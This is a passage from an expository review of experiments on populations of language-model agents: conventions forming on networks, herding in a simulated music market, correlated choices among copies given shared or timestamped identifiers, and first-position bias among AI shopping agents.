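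Both exceptions involved GPT-4o. For the pair she/he, "she" won 95% of runs on the fully connected network with 1,000 agents and every run with larger groups. On the regular network, "he" won 71% of runs with 1,000 agents, 95% with 10,000 and all of them with 100,000. For tall/short, "tall" won at least 99.5% of runs on the fully connected network, but "short" won at least 94.5% on the regular one. On the more even of the two irregular networks, "short" won between 54% and 88%. In both pairs, the reversal became more reliable as groups grew, so chance in small groups does not explain it.

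#### Repeated contact between neighbours

An agent with four neighbours and a memory of five rounds always remembers meeting at least one neighbour twice. If agents are instead paired at random in a group of 10,000, an agent's last five partners are almost always all different. Fixed neighbours can therefore build a shared history and agree with one another while the rest of the group uses the other word.

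Passaro and colleagues tested the effect of this repeated contact by reshuffling all the links before every interaction while keeping each agent's number of neighbours fixed. On a regular network, reshuffling makes every pair of agents equally likely to meet, as in random mixing. The different winners on the regular network must therefore come from lasting contact between neighbours.

It is less clear why that contact favours "he" and "short". One possibility is that patches of agreement on different words form, and the word whose agreement better resists disturbance spreads at the borders. A more negative eigenvalue means stronger resistance, and the values for GPT-4o fit this idea for both pairs, at −0.83 for "he" against −0.57 for "she" and −0.90 for "short" against −0.53 for "tall". But GPT-4o groups favour "his" on every network, although agreement on "her" has the more negative eigenvalue,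 so resistance to disturbance is not enough to predict which word wins.

Repeated contact can also help a group agree. Under random mixing, groups of 1,000 or more Llama 3.1 agents never agreed on "young" or "old". On the regular network and the more even irregular network, they agreed in every run at every size. When Passaro and colleagues reshuffled the links, agreement disappeared. Agreeing on "more" or "less" was harder. Groups of 1,000 or more agents did so only on the regular network, in 10% of runs with 1,000 agents.

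In smaller groups, the time to agree on the pair more/less depended much more on group size under random mixing than on the regular network. When the group grew from 100 to 200 agents, the average time rose from about 950 rounds to about 189,000 under random mixing, but only from 42 to 87 on the regular network. Under random mixing, agreement on this pair requires a rare run of chance events across the whole group, which quickly becomes less likely as the group grows.

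Fixed neighbours usually delay agreement on pairs where groups agree anyway, because patches of agents that have settled on different words must still resolve the conflict. With 10,000 QwQ agents, agreement took 1.3 to 12.2 times as long on the regular network with four neighbours per agent as under random mixing, depending on the word pair. With 16 neighbours, it took at most 1.8 times as long. GPT-4o and Phi-4 also slowed down on sparse networks, but Llama 3.1 showed no consistent pattern.

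#### How firmly an agreement holds

Passaro and colleagues also added committed agents to groups that already agreed. In most cases, the committed agents could overturn the agreement even as a minority of the group, and fewer were needed when they held well-connected positions. For most models, agreements were easier to overturn on networks than under random mixing.

Large groups of Llama 3.1 that started in full agreement on "short" abandoned it without any such agents, even under random mixing, although the stability test counts "short" as stable, with an eigenvalue of −0.071. The test assumes that an agent whose memory contains only "short" never says anything else. If an agent does slip and say "tall", the eigenvalue is so close to zero that about 14 meetings involve a memory that is no longer all "short" before the effect dies out. Even occasional slips could therefore accumulate and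 carry the group to "tall", which would explain the result.

### Limits of the simulated games

The results for large groups all come from stored responses in a game with two words and a memory of five rounds. Flint and colleagues report that the main patterns also appear with other memory lengths, other temperatures and equal rewards and penalties. In Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's live ten-letter games, however, increasing the memory from two rounds to ten slowed down decentralised networks and sped up centralised ones. More letters survived on the centralised networks, and the two-word simulations are a poor guide to such splits.

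The agents also cannot talk freely. Flint and colleagues tested a version in which copies gave short reasons for their choices and remembered them. Groups of neutral copies still developed a bias, and it still grew with group size, but further tests are needed to show whether reversal occurs there. In the main version, the copies answered before giving any reasons, so even QwQ, a model trained to reason at length, could not reason first. Reversal depends on how copies respond to mixed memories, and reasoning first could change those responses.

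All four models date from 2025 or earlier. *Who Is the Influencer?* tested newer models, such as Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, but only in mixed groups, so its results cannot show which word a group of identical copies of a newer model would favour.

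## Experiments: models that see what earlier models chose

A copy in the naming game sees only its last few rounds, so old choices soon drop out of its prompt. A running total, such as a download count, includes every past choice, and each newcomer sees it. If newcomers tend to pick whatever is ahead, an early lead grows. Social scientists call this cumulative advantage.

### How early choices gain weight

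The standard mathematical example is Pólya's urn, which starts with one red ball and one black ball. At each step someone draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds another ball of the same colour. If the first ball is red, the share of red rises from 1/2 to 2/3, so the next draw is twice as likely to be red as black. The 100th draw changes the share by less than one percentage point.

The share eventually settles, but at a different value in each run. Every final share between 0 and 1 is equally likely (Pemantle, 2007, *A survey of random processes with reinforcement*). One run may settle at 80% red and another at 30%, although the urn favours neither colour.

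A small bias has surprisingly little effect on this process. Suppose each red ball is 51/49 times as likely to be drawn as each black one. Red eventually takes over, because the number of red balls grows roughly in proportion to the number of black balls raised to the power 51/49. But that power is so close to 1 that red leads in only about 56% of runs after 720 draws and about 63% after a million. Under copying, a 51/49 tilt in every message decided nearly every run with 800 agents. The bias has more effect there because copying overwrites old choices, while the urn's first random draws affect every later draw.

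The outcome also depends on how closely each choice follows the record. In the basic urn, the chance of drawing a colour equals its share so far. *Strongly reinforced Pólya urns with graph-based competition* (2014) describes a result that if the chance rises faster than that, for example with the square of the number of balls, only one colour is drawn from some point on. Weaker feedback can even out the colours. Pemantle notes that if each draw adds 1,000 balls of the drawn colour and one of the other, the share of red always ends up at one half.

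### The Music Lab, with people and with models

*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) tested cumulative advantage on people. In this study, known as the Music Lab, 14,341 participants, mostly from a website for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some saw no download counts. The others entered one of eight separate "worlds", where they saw how often earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. One experiment showed the songs in a randomly ordered grid, and a second listed them with the most downloaded first.

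Seeing the counts made success more unequal and the worlds more different from one another. Both effects were larger with the ranked list. Songs that did best without counts rarely did badly in the other worlds, and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, adapted this design to 13 language models. They used a music generator to write 48 new songs, which reduced the risk that a model had met them in training, and presented them as titles and lyrics. Agents took turns, and each turn had three steps:

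1. The agent saw all 48 titles and picked four.
2. It read the lyrics of those four songs and answered yes or no to recommending each one.
3. The program added every yes to that song's count before the next agent's turn.

Each model had 17 worlds. One independent world had 1,440 agents, who saw no counts. Eight worlds of 720 agents showed the counts but shuffled the titles for every agent. Another eight worlds of 720 agents showed the counts and listed the titles from most to least recommended. All counts started at zero.

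Unlike Q and M, the songs were not equivalent options. A song's share of recommendations in the independent world measures its appeal to the model, which amounts to an individual bias for or against that song. Agents chose what to read from the titles alone, so this appeal partly reflects which titles the model tends to pick.

Within each world, the agents were copies of one model, but their prompts differed from the start because each agent had a persona with an age, a gender, a country and two favourite genres of music. The early leaders in a world could therefore depend on which personas came first as well as on randomness in each answer. Without personas, the first agents might have made more similar choices, and the worlds might have differed less.

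### Divergence and unpredictability

Hashemi and colleagues used two main measures. Both start from a song's market share, which is its recommendations r(i) divided by all recommendations R in the same world:

p(i) = r(i) / R

Divergence measures how far the shares in an influence world w, meaning one that shows counts, moved from those in the independent world:

D = Σ p_w(i) × log[p_w(i) / p_ind(i)]

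The sum runs over all 48 songs. The researchers first added half a recommendation to every song's count so that no share was zero. D is zero if the two sets of shares are the same.

Unpredictability measures how much parallel worlds differ from one another. For each song, the researchers took the absolute difference in its share between two worlds and averaged it over all 28 pairs of the eight worlds. U is the average of these values over the 48 songs:

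U = (1/48) Σ_i [average over pairs of worlds j, k of |p_j(i) − p_k(i)|]

Multiplying U by 24 gives a more intuitive figure, the fraction of recommendations that would have to go to different songs to make one world match another.

If all eight worlds moved towards the same unexpected song, D would be high and U low, and the group would have a collective bias that did not appear in its independent choices. If the worlds moved towards different songs, both measures would be high, and chance would have decided much of the outcome.

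Both measures were high when agents saw ranked lists. U averaged 0.024 across the 13 models, so 57% of recommendations would have to change for one world to match another. When agents saw no counts, the figure was about 7%. Hashemi and colleagues calculated this baseline by splitting the independent agents into random halves. The halves can differ only through sampling noise, so a value near zero is little evidence about the models. But it does show that worlds of 720 agents are large enough to clearly distinguish the differences under influence from noise.

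Average divergence with ranked lists was 1.19. If the measure uses natural logarithms, a typical recommendation went to a song with about 3.3 times the share it had in the independent world. The models diverged about nine times as far as people did in the original Music Lab data when the list was shuffled, and four times as far when it was ranked. The ratio is smaller for ranked lists because ranking increased divergence much more in people than in the models.

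The comparison with people is loose because the two experiments used different songs and procedures. Participants in the Music Lab heard the songs, could sample as many as they wanted and chose whether to download them, while the agents read lyrics, had to sample four and made recommendations. Hashemi and colleagues treat the human figures as a qualitative benchmark and say that a matched experiment with people is needed to rule out these differences as the explanation.

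The comparison between models is more reliable, because all 13 saw the same songs and did the same task. Five were reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. With ranked lists, the eight non-reasoning models diverged 3.2 times as far as the reasoning models on average and were nearly twice as unpredictable. Three of the reasoning models, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, were slightly less unpredictable than people. The smallest model, Google's Gemma 3 4B, diverged more than eight times as far as people.

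The reasoning models also scored much higher on a general index of capability, averaging 32, compared with 11 for the other models. Divergence fell as that score rose, so the cause may be general capability rather than reasoning. Running one model with its reasoning switched on and off would distinguish between the two explanations. The study did not include the leading models of late 2026, which are more capable than any of the 13 it tested. The trend suggests that they would be less susceptible on this task.

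When the researchers lowered the temperature from 1.0 to 0.7, average divergence in the eight non-reasoning models rose slightly, from 1.62 to 1.75. This may be because agents follow a visible lead more consistently at a lower temperature.

### What the first 30 agents decided

To measure how much early choices mattered, Hashemi and colleagues correlated each song's share among the first 30 agents in a world with its share among all later agents. They compared this with the correlation between the song's final share and its appeal in the independent world. The table shows both correlations for people and for a selection of models.

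| Population | Appeal, shuffled list | First 30, shuffled list | Appeal, ranked list | First 30, ranked list |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| People | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4o | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.12 | 1.00 |
| Average, reasoning models | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
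| Average, other models | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.34 | 0.93 |

The first 30 agents' choices predicted later popularity better than appeal did for all 13 models when the lists were ranked, and for all except GPT-5 when they were shuffled. For people, early choices were the better predictor only when the list was ranked.

A high correlation with the first 30 agents' choices can occur without cumulative advantage, because agents that strongly prefer certain songs would choose alike early and late even without seeing any counts. The evidence for cumulative advantage is stronger when a song's appeal predicts the outcome poorly and the first agents' choices predict it well. The most extreme case is Gemma 3 4B, whose later agents reproduced the early shares almost exactly, whatever those shares were.

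This is nearly the reverse of the Q-and-M result, where every group of Llama 3.1 ended on the same letter although first choices were almost evenly split. In the music study, each model had measurable preferences at the start, but its groups often ended up with different favourites. One possible reason, based on the urn, is that a complete record preserves the effects of early chance. But the type of record may not be the whole explanation, because the tasks differ in many other ways and no model was tested on both.

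### Separating counts from positions

In the ranked list, a popular song had both a high count and a place near the top. An agent biased towards the first few titles would keep choosing the most popular songs even if it ignored the counts.

Shuffling the list removes this problem, as it did in the Q-and-M game, because a preference for early places then doesn't favor any particular song. All 13 models still diverged clearly from their independent choices and became less predictable, so the counts alone were enough to cause cumulative advantage.

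Ranking the list increased divergence in 12 of the 13 models. Position bias could have contributed, but a ranked list also makes the most popular songs easier to find, and the prompt told agents that the list was in order of recommendations. The experiment changed all of these together, so it is hard to tell how much each one mattered.

Hashemi and colleagues checked for position bias in the independent world, where the order was random. Most models chose almost evenly from all 48 places, and only Gemma 3 4B and GPT-4o mini showed a modest preference for early ones. This suggests that position bias contributed little, unless showing the counts made agents more likely to choose from the top. They propose listing the least popular songs first, so that agents that follow counts would choose from the bottom of the list and agents that prefer early places would choose from the top.

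People had a much stronger position bias, and later human experiments suggest that this bias explains much of the original ranked list's effect. *Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends* (2021) cites a study in which position had twice the effect of social influence. It also reports that Abeliuk and colleagues found that ranking increased unpredictability more than social influence did. *Taming the Unpredictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence*, by Abeliuk, Berbeglia and colleagues, concludes that cultural markets are not inherently unpredictable.

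Counts may also affect both which songs an agent reads and which it then recommends. In the human data, *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012) found that social influence affected which songs people sampled but not whether they downloaded them. The models' choice of titles seems to matter too. When Hashemi and colleagues let agents read 12 songs instead of four, average divergence fell from 1.19 to 0.75. Showing the counts only when agents choose what to read, or only when they recommend, would measure each effect directly.

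### Whether early leads fade

An option's early lead may not last. In *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, van de Rijt (2019) gives the condition for an inferior option to stay ahead, which is that the next person must choose it with a probability at least as high as its share so far. Suppose only 15% of people would choose option A on their own, but by chance 95% of the first choices are A. If later people go halfway between their own preference and the crowd's, they choose A 55% of the time. This is still a majority but below 95%, so A's share falls and the next people see a weaker signal.

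Van de Rijt tested this on the Music Lab data by splitting the downloads in each world into an earlier and a later half. In 15 of the 16 worlds, the later downloads matched the songs' appeal more closely than the earlier ones. The later downloads matched it nearly as closely as samples of people who had seen no download counts.

Hashemi and colleagues applied the same test to their models and found no consistent correction. With ranked lists, the match with appeal rose in some worlds and fell in others, and the average change was close to zero. They call lasting departures from appeal "runaway cascades", but add that correction might still occur in longer sequences.

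Correction could take a very long time. Suppose each agent ignores the counts with probability ε and otherwise chooses in proportion to them. The gap between an option's share and its appeal then shrinks on average in proportion to n^(−ε), where n is the number of choices so far. At ε = 0.5, which matches van de Rijt's example, the gap halves each time the number of choices quadruples. At ε = 0.1, the number of choices must grow about 1,000-fold to halve the gap. A world of 720 agents is too short to distinguish such slow correction from a permanent lead.

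### Preferences for names in growing networks

Cumulative advantage can also combine with a bias towards particular names. In *Emergence of Scale-Free Networks in Social Interactions among Large Language Models*, De Marzo, Pietronero and Garcia (2023) had copies of OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo join a simulated social network one at a time. Every member had a random three-character name. Each newcomer saw a list of all existing members in random order and chose a fixed number of them to connect to.

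The researchers varied whether newcomers saw how many connections each member had, and whether members kept their names or the program reshuffled the names at every step:

| | Connection counts shown | Connection counts hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Names kept | A handful of members got almost all the links | Links were very uneven, and latecomers could become popular |
| Names reshuffled | Links were uneven, much as in real online networks | Links were spread as if at random |

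When newcomers could not see the counts, they could not follow popularity, so the uneven links must have come from the names. The unevenness disappeared when the program reshuffled the names. De Marzo and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5-turbo preferred character sequences that were common in its training text, though they did not test this explanation. Randomising the order of the list did not remove the preference, because a favoured name stayed with the same member wherever it appeared.

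When names were reshuffled and counts were visible, a member's chance of getting a new link was roughly proportional to the number it already had, as in Pólya's urn. With fixed names, the model's preference for certain names multiplied that chance at every step, as in the biased urn, though the bias was probably much larger than 51/49. If a name is twice as likely to be chosen as a rival with the same count, its count grows as the square of the rival's, and it soon has nearly all the links.

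Without the reshuffled runs, this preference for names could easily have been mistaken for a strong tendency to follow popularity. The same uncertainty affects a later study, *Homophily-induced Emergence of Biased Structures in LLM-based Multi-Agent AI Systems*, in which Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025) grew networks with four small models and gave each newcomer a random selection of members to choose from. When newcomers saw only names and connection counts, the networks resembled those produced by always picking the best-connected members, a rule stronger than proportional feedback.

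Mehdizadeh and Hilbert acknowledge not controlling for preferences for names. They argue that the effect was probably minor when newcomers also saw traits such as age or political orientation, because those traits strongly affected the choices. This argument does not apply to the runs with connection counts alone, where a preference for certain names could explain some of the apparent attraction to popular members. Repeating those runs with the names reshuffled would show how much.

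## Experiments: models that choose without communicating

Copies in a naming game succeed by choosing the same name, but other tasks fail if every copy does the same thing. A group may need one third of its members to take on a job while the rest stay free, or buying agents may need to spread their orders across suppliers. If the copies cannot communicate, their shared weights and prompts become an obstacle because they can lead the copies to make the same choice.

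### Why copies need something that differs

A deterministic program always gives the same output for the same input. If several copies receive identical inputs, either all of them take part in a task or none do, even if the task needs one third of them to take part.

Computer scientists study this problem as leader election, in which identical machines must choose exactly one of themselves as leader. Fraigniaud, Gelles and Lotker (2021) explain in *The Topology of Randomized Symmetry-Breaking Distributed Computing* that no deterministic algorithm can do this if the machines are indistinguishable, but that machines making independent random draws can. If 20 machines each volunteer with probability 1/20, exactly one volunteers 38% of the time. If they can see the result and try again, they eventually succeed.

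However, the draws must be independent. Fraigniaud and colleagues prove that machines that communicate only through a common board can elect a leader only if at least one of them has a source of random bits that no other machine uses. If they all use the same source, they stay identical.

Unique identifiers can also break the symmetry. *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020) describes an algorithm in which machines in a ring pass their identifiers along, and the one with the largest identifier becomes the leader. But a copy that cannot communicate cannot determine whether its identifier is the largest, because it can only compare it with something already in its prompt.

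Many language models put nearly all the probability on one answer, even when asked to choose at random. Randomly sampling their answers then produces little variety.

### Copies that are told to differ

In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models to name things such as a city, a colour or a month. One version of the prompt promised a reward only if another language model gave a different answer. The researchers asked each model 12 questions, 50 times each, and calculated how often two answers from the same model matched. They also ran the experiment with people.

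| Instruction | Two copies of a model | Two people |
|---|---:|---:|
| Name any valid answer | 58% | 14% |
| Match the other's answer | 72% | 31% |
| Differ from the other's answer | 27% | 4% |

The models understood the task and often considered choosing something obscure in their written reasoning, but two copies that reason alike can pick the same obscure answer. Two copies of Google's Gemma 3 27B gave the same answer 93% of the time when the prompt rewarded different answers, about as often as with no incentive.

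Raising the temperature to its maximum helped, but people still did better. Telling the models that the other player was an identical copy lowered agreement by only two percentage points. Pairing different models helped more, reducing matches to 8%.

Part of the problem is that the models did not use the randomness they could produce. When Ballestero and colleagues told them to list up to 100 valid answers and pick one at random, two copies matched only 12% of the time.

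In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had copies of a model play games in pairs and told each copy that the other player was the same model. The researchers scored each game so that 0 was the equilibrium result without coordination, 1 the best joint result and −1 the worst. Several open models, including Gemma 3 12B, did well in games that rewarded matching but scored below −0.5 when the copies had to choose different actions.

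OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 when the copies had to choose different actions. Two copies with identical prompts could not do this, because they would choose among k actions with the same probabilities and so match at least 1/k of the time. Their prompts must therefore have differed. Sinishaw and colleagues queried one copy as Player 1 and the other as Player 2, so a rule such as "Player 1 takes A" would have been enough. However, they say in their discussion that the copies had no player index to break the tie.

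### A target of one third

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, gave groups of four copies a shared goal. Each copy chose whether to participate, without seeing the others' choices. If f is the fraction that participates and q the target, the group's loss is

(f − q)²

The target was one third. The prompt did not ask for a random choice or mention the size of the group. Each possible number of participants gives the following loss:

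| Participants | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Loss | 0.111 | 0.007 | 0.028 | 0.174 | 0.444 |

The loss is lowest when exactly one copy participates, but the copies had no way to agree on which one. If each participates independently with probability 1/3, the average loss is 0.056, half the loss when nobody participates. The researchers used this as their reference. If a single random draw instead decides for all four copies, so that all participate with probability 1/3 and otherwise none do, the average loss is 0.222. Each copy participates one third of the time in both cases, so measuring one copy's average rate cannot distinguish them.

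### How an identifier becomes a decision

The prompt also contained a line called agent_id, which had nothing to do with the task and held a random identifier of 32 hexadecimal digits (0 to 9 and a to f). The identifier can be read as a number, and dividing it by the number of possible values, 2^128, gives a fraction between 0 and 1.

Ezaki and colleagues found that some models behaved as if they compared this fraction with the target and participated if the fraction was smaller. With a target of 1/3, a copy whose identifier begins 382e (about 0.22) participates, and one whose identifier begins b482 (about 0.71) stays out. One third of random identifiers fall below 1/3, so the rule gives the right average rate.

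To test for this rule, the researchers showed single copies 64 identifiers, chosen so that the threshold rule and a rival rule (participate if the number is divisible by three) gave the same result for half of them. They also varied the target from 1/2 to 1/5. They measured a rule's effect as the participation rate when the rule required participation minus the rate when it did not, so a model that always followed the rule would score 1.

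The average threshold effect across the targets was 0.80 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and 0.68 for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. GPT-5.4 mini leaned towards divisibility instead, and GPT-6 Luna mixed the two rules.

Reasoning seems to tie the choice to the identifier. With reasoning switched off, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 followed neither rule. With reasoning on, GPT-6 Sol gave the same decision on the same identifier 92% of the time and Gemini 88%. Independent draws at the same rates would match about 50% of the time. The tests measure only behaviour, so they do not show what calculation a model performs internally.

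### Private, shared and timestamped identifiers

The researchers then ran 64 groups of each model under several conditions that differed only in the identifying line:

| Identifying line | GPT-6 Sol: participation | Loss | Unanimous groups | Gemini 3.8 Flash: participation | Loss | Unanimous groups |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0.24 | 0.067 | 39% | 0.00 | 0.111 | 100% |
| Private random identifiers | 0.36 | 0.041 | 13% | 0.30 | 0.047 | 20% |
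| One shared identifier | 0.36 | 0.211 | 91% | 0.32 | 0.192 | 88% |
| Identifiers with the same timestamp | 0.95 | 0.385 | 78% | 0.93 | 0.368 | 73% |
| *Independent draws at 1/3* | *0.33* | *0.056* | *21%* | *0.33* | *0.056* | *21%* |

With private identifiers, the threshold rule substituted for independent draws, because each copy had its own random number to compare with the target. The losses were slightly below the reference, probably because of the particular identifiers the groups received.

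With a shared identifier, all four copies compared the same number with the same target. The average participation rate hardly changed, but most groups were unanimous, and the loss was nearly twice what it would have been if nobody had ever participated.

Identical prompts alone did not have this effect on GPT-6 Sol. Without an identifier, 39% of its groups were unanimous, close to the 33% expected if each copy had decided independently, participating at the model's average rate.

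Gemini, by contrast, never participated without an identifier. In an earlier run, the summaries of its reasoning often included the argument that identical agents with identical prompts would choose alike, so it was better if none participated than if all did. This is correct for deterministic copies, but copies that randomized their choices could have halved the loss.

In the last condition, every copy had a different identifier, but all four identifiers were created in the same millisecond. They followed the common UUIDv7 standard, in which the first 12 hexadecimal digits encode the creation time. The standard counts time from 1970, and 2026 is very early in its range, so the identifiers had values of only about 1/157. Such values will stay below one third until about the year 4940, so by the threshold rule all the copies should participate, and nearly all did. Unique identifiers are therefore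 not enough to make copies choose differently if the leading digits are the same.

The researchers checked this explanation by giving single copies identifiers dated 2016, 2026 or 2036 and targets between 1/120 and 1/220, so that some identifiers fell just below the target and others just above it. GPT-6 Sol participated 95% of the time when its identifier was below the target and 0.5% of the time when it was above. Gemini showed the same pattern more weakly, at 41% and 0%.

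### Three parts of the loss

Shared and timestamped identifiers both raise the loss, but for different reasons. Let Y_i be 1 if copy i participates and 0 if it does not, let p_i be its probability of participating, and let p̄ be the average of the four probabilities. The expected loss is then

(p̄ − q)² + (1/16) Σ_i p_i(1 − p_i) + (2/16) Σ_{i<j} Cov(Y_i, Y_j)

The first term is the bias of the mean, which is zero if the copies participate at the target rate on average. The second is the individual variance, the part that would remain if the copies chose independently. The third is the covariance, which is positive when copies tend to participate or stay out together.

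Suppose each of the four copies participates with probability 1/3. The bias is then zero, and the individual variance is 4 × (1/3 × 2/3)/16, or 0.056. If the copies choose independently, this is the whole loss. If all four follow one shared identifier, any two copies both participate with probability 1/3 instead of 1/9, so each pair has a covariance of 2/9. The six pairs add 2 × 6 × (2/9)/16, or 0.167, which raises the loss to 0.222.

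If all four copies always participate, both the variance and the covariance are zero, and the whole loss of 0.444 is bias.

The measured losses divide in the same way:

| Model and identifiers | Bias of the mean | Individual variance | Covariance | Loss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-6 Sol, private | 0.001 | 0.057 | −0.016 | 0.041 |
| GPT-6 Sol, shared | 0.001 | 0.057 | 0.153 | 0.211 |
| GPT-6 Sol, same timestamp | 0.375 | 0.013 | −0.002 | 0.385 |
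| Gemini 3.8 Flash, shared | 0.000 | 0.054 | 0.138 | 0.192 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, same timestamp | 0.351 | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.368 |

Ezaki and colleagues added this analysis after collecting the data. The covariances imply a correlation of about 0.90 for GPT-6 Sol and 0.85 for Gemini between two copies that share an identifier.

Correlation does more relative harm in larger groups. For N copies that each participate with probability p and have a correlation of ρ between any two, the variance of f is

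[p(1 − p)/N] × [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

With 100 independent copies and p = 1/3, this is 0.002, because individual deviations average out. With perfect correlation it is 0.222, the same as in a group of four. The experiment used only groups of four, so this calculation assumes that the correlation stays the same in larger groups.

### Predicting groups from single copies

The researchers fixed their predictions before running the groups. They sorted identifiers into four kinds, by whether the number was below the threshold and whether it was divisible by three, and used the single-copy tests to estimate how often a model participated for each kind. They used these rates as each group member's probability of participating and calculated the chances of zero to four participants.

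For GPT-6 Sol, this method predicted a loss of 0.197 with a shared identifier and 0.376 with timestamped identifiers, close to the observed 0.211 and 0.385. For Gemini, it predicted 0.185 and 0.340, and the observed losses were 0.192 and 0.368.

An alternative method used the model's overall participation rate and how much that rate varied between identifiers, but ignored which identifiers a group had received. It predicted the average loss with a shared identifier about as well as the first method did. But for GPT-6 Sol with timestamped identifiers, it predicted a loss of only 0.191, half the actual loss. Across the private, shared and timestamped conditions, the first method typically assigned the observed number of participants about 2.2 times the probability that the alternative did. Measurements on single copies can therefore predict how a group that does not communicate will behave,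 provided the measurements cover the kinds of input the group will receive.

The predictions failed when the identifiers were the numbers 1 to 4. These are tiny as 128-bit values, so under the threshold rule nearly every copy should have participated, with losses of 0.37 for GPT-6 Sol and 0.34 for Gemini. The actual losses were 0.075 and 0.043. GPT-6 Sol's copies participated in 92% of groups when their number was 1, 2% when it was 2, 100% when it was 3 and 34% when it was 4. Most of the available summaries of its reasoning mentioned remainders or divisibility, so it seems to have used a different rule for small numbers.

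The threshold rule's effect was also much weaker at a target of one half, where it was 0.33 for GPT-6 Sol and close to zero or slightly negative for the Gemini models.

Across the whole project, which included other tasks, the researchers made 89 predictions in advance, and 21 failed. Many of the predictions were related, so this fraction is not a general error rate. The researchers did not register the predictions with an outside body.

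### Changing the label or asking for randomness

The name of the identifier field also affected the results. Renaming agent_id to record_id makes the identifier look like a property of the task instead of the agent. Under the new name, sharing an identifier raised GPT-6 Sol's loss from 0.055 to 0.149, a smaller increase than under the original name, though 59% of groups were still unanimous. Gemini mostly stopped participating. When copies saw both their own agent_id and a shared record_id, they mainly used the agent_id, and the loss stayed close to its level with private identifiers.

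The researchers also told each agent to participate with probability 1/3, at random and independently of the others. With a shared identifier, 61% of GPT-6 Sol's groups and 69% of Gemini's were still unanimous, compared with the 18% and 40% expected if copies with the same participation rates had chosen independently. Without an identifier, GPT-6 Sol participated only 3% of the time and Gemini never did. The copies did not reliably randomize their choices when the instruction gave them no source of randomness.

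Removing identifiers may not remove the correlation either, because other parts of the prompt can affect choices in the same way. In tests with Japanese prompts and no identifier, GPT-6 Sol participated more often if the length of an irrelevant subject line, or the code number of the line's first distinctive character, was divisible by three. In a follow-up with new Japanese subject lines, participation was 43 percentage points higher for lines with either feature. The effect did not appear in English.

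Mixing models might not help much if they follow the same rule. Given the same identifier, GPT-6 Sol and the Gemini models made the same decision in 91% to 95% of cases, compared with 53% expected by chance. By contrast, when Ballestero and colleagues asked open-ended questions and told different models to differ, the models rarely gave the same answer. However, Ezaki and colleagues did not test mixed groups.

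### Supplying a random number

In another condition, each copy had a private random number between 0 and 1 instead of the identifier. The prompt did not explain how to use the number, but in all 768 answers, GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6 Luna participated exactly when it was below one third. The loss was 0.051 for all three models, close to the reference. If the whole group shared a single random number, the same rule would make either every copy participate or none.

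Models do not always use a random number this way. In *Crowded at the Frontier*, Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026) ran a small pilot of the minority game, in which 11 agents repeatedly choose side A or B, and those on the less crowded side gain a point while the others lose one. Groups of only Gemini 3.1 Pro copies lost an average of 0.40 points per agent per round, whereas agents choosing by fair coin flips would lose about 0.25. The copies therefore split less evenly than chance would, although they could see which side had won the last three rounds.

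In groups that mixed Gemini 3.1 Pro with the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Chong and colleagues gave each agent a private random number and told it that it could use or ignore the number. An agent could have simulated a fair coin flip by choosing A whenever its number was below one half. Gemini 3.1 Pro's choices matched this rule in 58% of cases, compared with 50% by chance, and its average result did not reliably improve.

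The results may differ because the participation task stated a target probability of 1/3, which a copy could compare directly with its number. The minority game stated no target probability, and copies could also base their choices on the record of past rounds. The two experiments also used different models and reasoning settings, so comparing them does not show which of these differences mattered.

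## Order effects in simulated markets and deployed agents

Agents that shop for different customers have no reason to match or avoid one another. Each picks one product from a list, so a preference for the first product listed does not grow through copying the way a preference for a letter can in a naming game. The effect of this preference on total sales depends on whether all the agents see the list in the same order.

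Suppose 1,000 agents choose between two equal products, and each picks the one listed first with probability 0.563. If they all see the same list, the first seller makes about 563 sales and the second about 437. If a program shuffles the list separately for each agent, each product comes first about half the time, and each seller makes about 500 sales. Shuffling the list once a day for everyone is fair in the long run, but on any given day the seller listed first still makes about 563 sales.

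Adding more agents does not remove the first seller's advantage, because a larger group averages out chance but not bias. Shuffling the order for each agent does remove it, but doesn't make the agents choose better. Agents that always take the first product will still buy the worse of two products half the time.

### What the first place is worth

The 56.3% figure comes from *A Cue's Hidden Price*, in which Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) audited AI shoppers. In 14,976 trials, GPT-4o chose between two products with matching ratings and specifications, one of which carried an extra sentence such as "Only a few left in stock." The researchers raised that product's price in steps, up to 26% above its rival's, to find the premium at which GPT-4o chose it half the time.

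To separate the effect of order from that of price, they put the sentence on each product equally often and showed the product with the sentence first in half of the trials at every price. The stock warning offset a price premium of 6.1% when its product came first, but only 0.9% when it came second.

GPT-4o picked the first product in 56.3% of these trials, and in about 65% when the added sentence had little effect. Both figures are averages over trials in which the products usually differed. When Buecheler and colleagues removed the sentence and set equal prices, every model picked the first product almost every time. If every buyer saw the same list of two identical products, the first seller could therefore get nearly all of 1,000 sales instead of 563.

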